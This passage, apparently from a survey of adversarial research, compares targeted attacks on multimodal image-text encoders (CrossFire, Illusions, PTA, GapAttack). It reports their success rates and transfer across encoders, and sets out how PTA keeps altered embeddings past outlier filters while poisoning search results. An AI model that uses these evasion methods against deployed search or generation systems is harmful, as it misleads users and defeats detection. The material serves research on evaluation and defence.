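CrossFire, Dou and colleagues' attack, avoids the gap by turning the target text into a picture with an image generator, then moving the source's embedding towards that picture's embedding. On 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16, CrossFire reached a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its picture, and the Illusions attack reached 0.93 with the text. Despite these similar scores, 98% of the pictures generated from CrossFire's embeddings showed the target, compared with 51% for Illusions.

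That test used one target, "A huge tiger", and the judge chose among only ten labels. Zhang, Jha and colleagues had reported 64% for Illusions with random targets, so the comparison may understate Illusions' performance. CrossFire did worse on a target with two elements, "A dog is playing ball". Both the dog and the ball appeared in 56% of the generated pictures but only 14% of the generated texts. In Sawai and Zhou's captioning test on MS-COCO photographs, CrossFire had no clear advantage over the other older attacks. Illusions, CrossFire and a third method, PTA, scored 54% or 55%, and GapAttack scored 62%.

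*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PTA (Proxy Targeted Attack) to address a different uncertainty, that an attacker rarely knows the exact words a user will type. A photograph altered to match "A photo of an elephant" may rank poorly for "A walking elephant". PTA therefore maximises the average similarity to a set of likely phrases, much as the majority vote in hashing attacks found a code for a whole class. The table gives success rates in percent on phrases the attack had not used, with a budget of 8, averaged over three encoders and two datasets.

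| Attack | Classification of the altered image | First place in a text search for images |
|---|---|---|
| CrossFire | 35.1 | 0.0 |
| Illusions | 93.2 | 46.5 |
| PTA | 98.3 | 77.7 |

The geometry explains why CrossFire fails in text search. Here the altered photograph is one of the candidates, and it can move along g while the others stay where they are. In the earlier example, an ordinary photograph at −0.4 loses 0.2 from its cosine with any text query, while an altered one at 0.4 gains 0.2, so the altered photograph starts 0.4 ahead of every ordinary one. CrossFire loses this advantage because it imitates a picture, and its altered photograph then has to compete with real photographs of the target. GapAttack's added term should have the same drawback in text search, but Sawai and Zhou tested retrieval only with the altered photograph as the query.

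Leaving the image region also makes an altered photograph easier to detect. When the search system filtered out unusual embeddings, Illusions fell from 46.5% to 14.8%. PTA has an optional term that keeps the embedding near ordinary images, and with it success fell only from 77.7% to 61.8%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues derive the trade-off for an attacker who could place the embedding anywhere:

smallest average squared distance to the target texts = ( max(gap − r, 0) )² + spread of the target texts

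The gap is the distance between the centre of the target texts and the centre of related ordinary images, and r is the maximum distance from the image centre at which an embedding passes the filter. With a gap of 0.8 and r = 0.5, an embedding that passes can get no closer than 0.3 to the target texts' centre. A smaller gap would make it easier to match the target and stay undetected.

### When a targeted attack does more untargeted damage

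PTA also reverses the usual relation between targeted and untargeted goals in one respect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added altered photographs to a search collection and measured how often the correct photograph still came first for ordinary text queries. On ImageBind, this rate was 41.0% without an attack. Four untargeted attacks lowered it to between 36.9% and 38.5% when altered photographs made up 10% of the collection. PTA lowered it to 20.0% when they made up only 1%.

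If untargeted attacks removed 10% of the correct photographs from the results, a rate of 41% would fall by about 4 points, close to the drop the strongest of them caused. A photograph aimed at many phrases can also rank first for many other people's queries. The effect was even larger on LanguageBind, another multimodal encoder, where PTA reduced the rate from 39.6% to 12.3%. It was much smaller on One-PEACE, where the rate fell from 37.5% to 32.8%.

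### How independent is the other system?

A second encoder is a useful check only if it differs enough from the first. Dou and colleagues computed CrossFire images on ImageBind and tested them on a system that used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The target appeared in 92% of the pictures that system generated, but ImageBind's image encoder was built from CLIP. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that every Illusions image computed on ImageBind also worked on a version of OpenCLIP with a similar architecture, and none worked on a version with a different architecture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured rates between 25% and 35% for the same attack across four encoders, so the size of the effect depends on the test.

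Amazon's Titan is a harder case because outsiders don't know its design. Titan assigned the target label to only 3% of the images that Zhang, Jha and colleagues computed on open encoders. When they continued the search with queries to Titan, the rate rose to 42%. The higher rate shows that Titan is vulnerable to an attacker who can query it, but it isn't evidence that a match in one encoder carries over to another.

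What it means to reach the target therefore depends on the system that uses the image:

| System | The attack has reached the target if | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that compares an image with texts | The target text ranks first | Phrases that the attacker did not use |
| Text search for images | The altered image outranks genuine images of the target | New queries on a realistic collection |
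| Match threshold | The similarity exceeds τ | A threshold set on genuine image–text pairs |
| Caption or image generator | The output shows the target | A separate model or a person who judges the output |
| Unrelated model | That model recognises the target in the altered image | A judge with controls like those of Yang and Zhou |

Yang and Zhou recommend using at least one independent judge, checked with both real and shuffled targets, to test claims about what an altered image shows. They also ask experimenters to compare their attack with stronger standard ones, and to apply similarity-based claims only to the encoder that produced the score.
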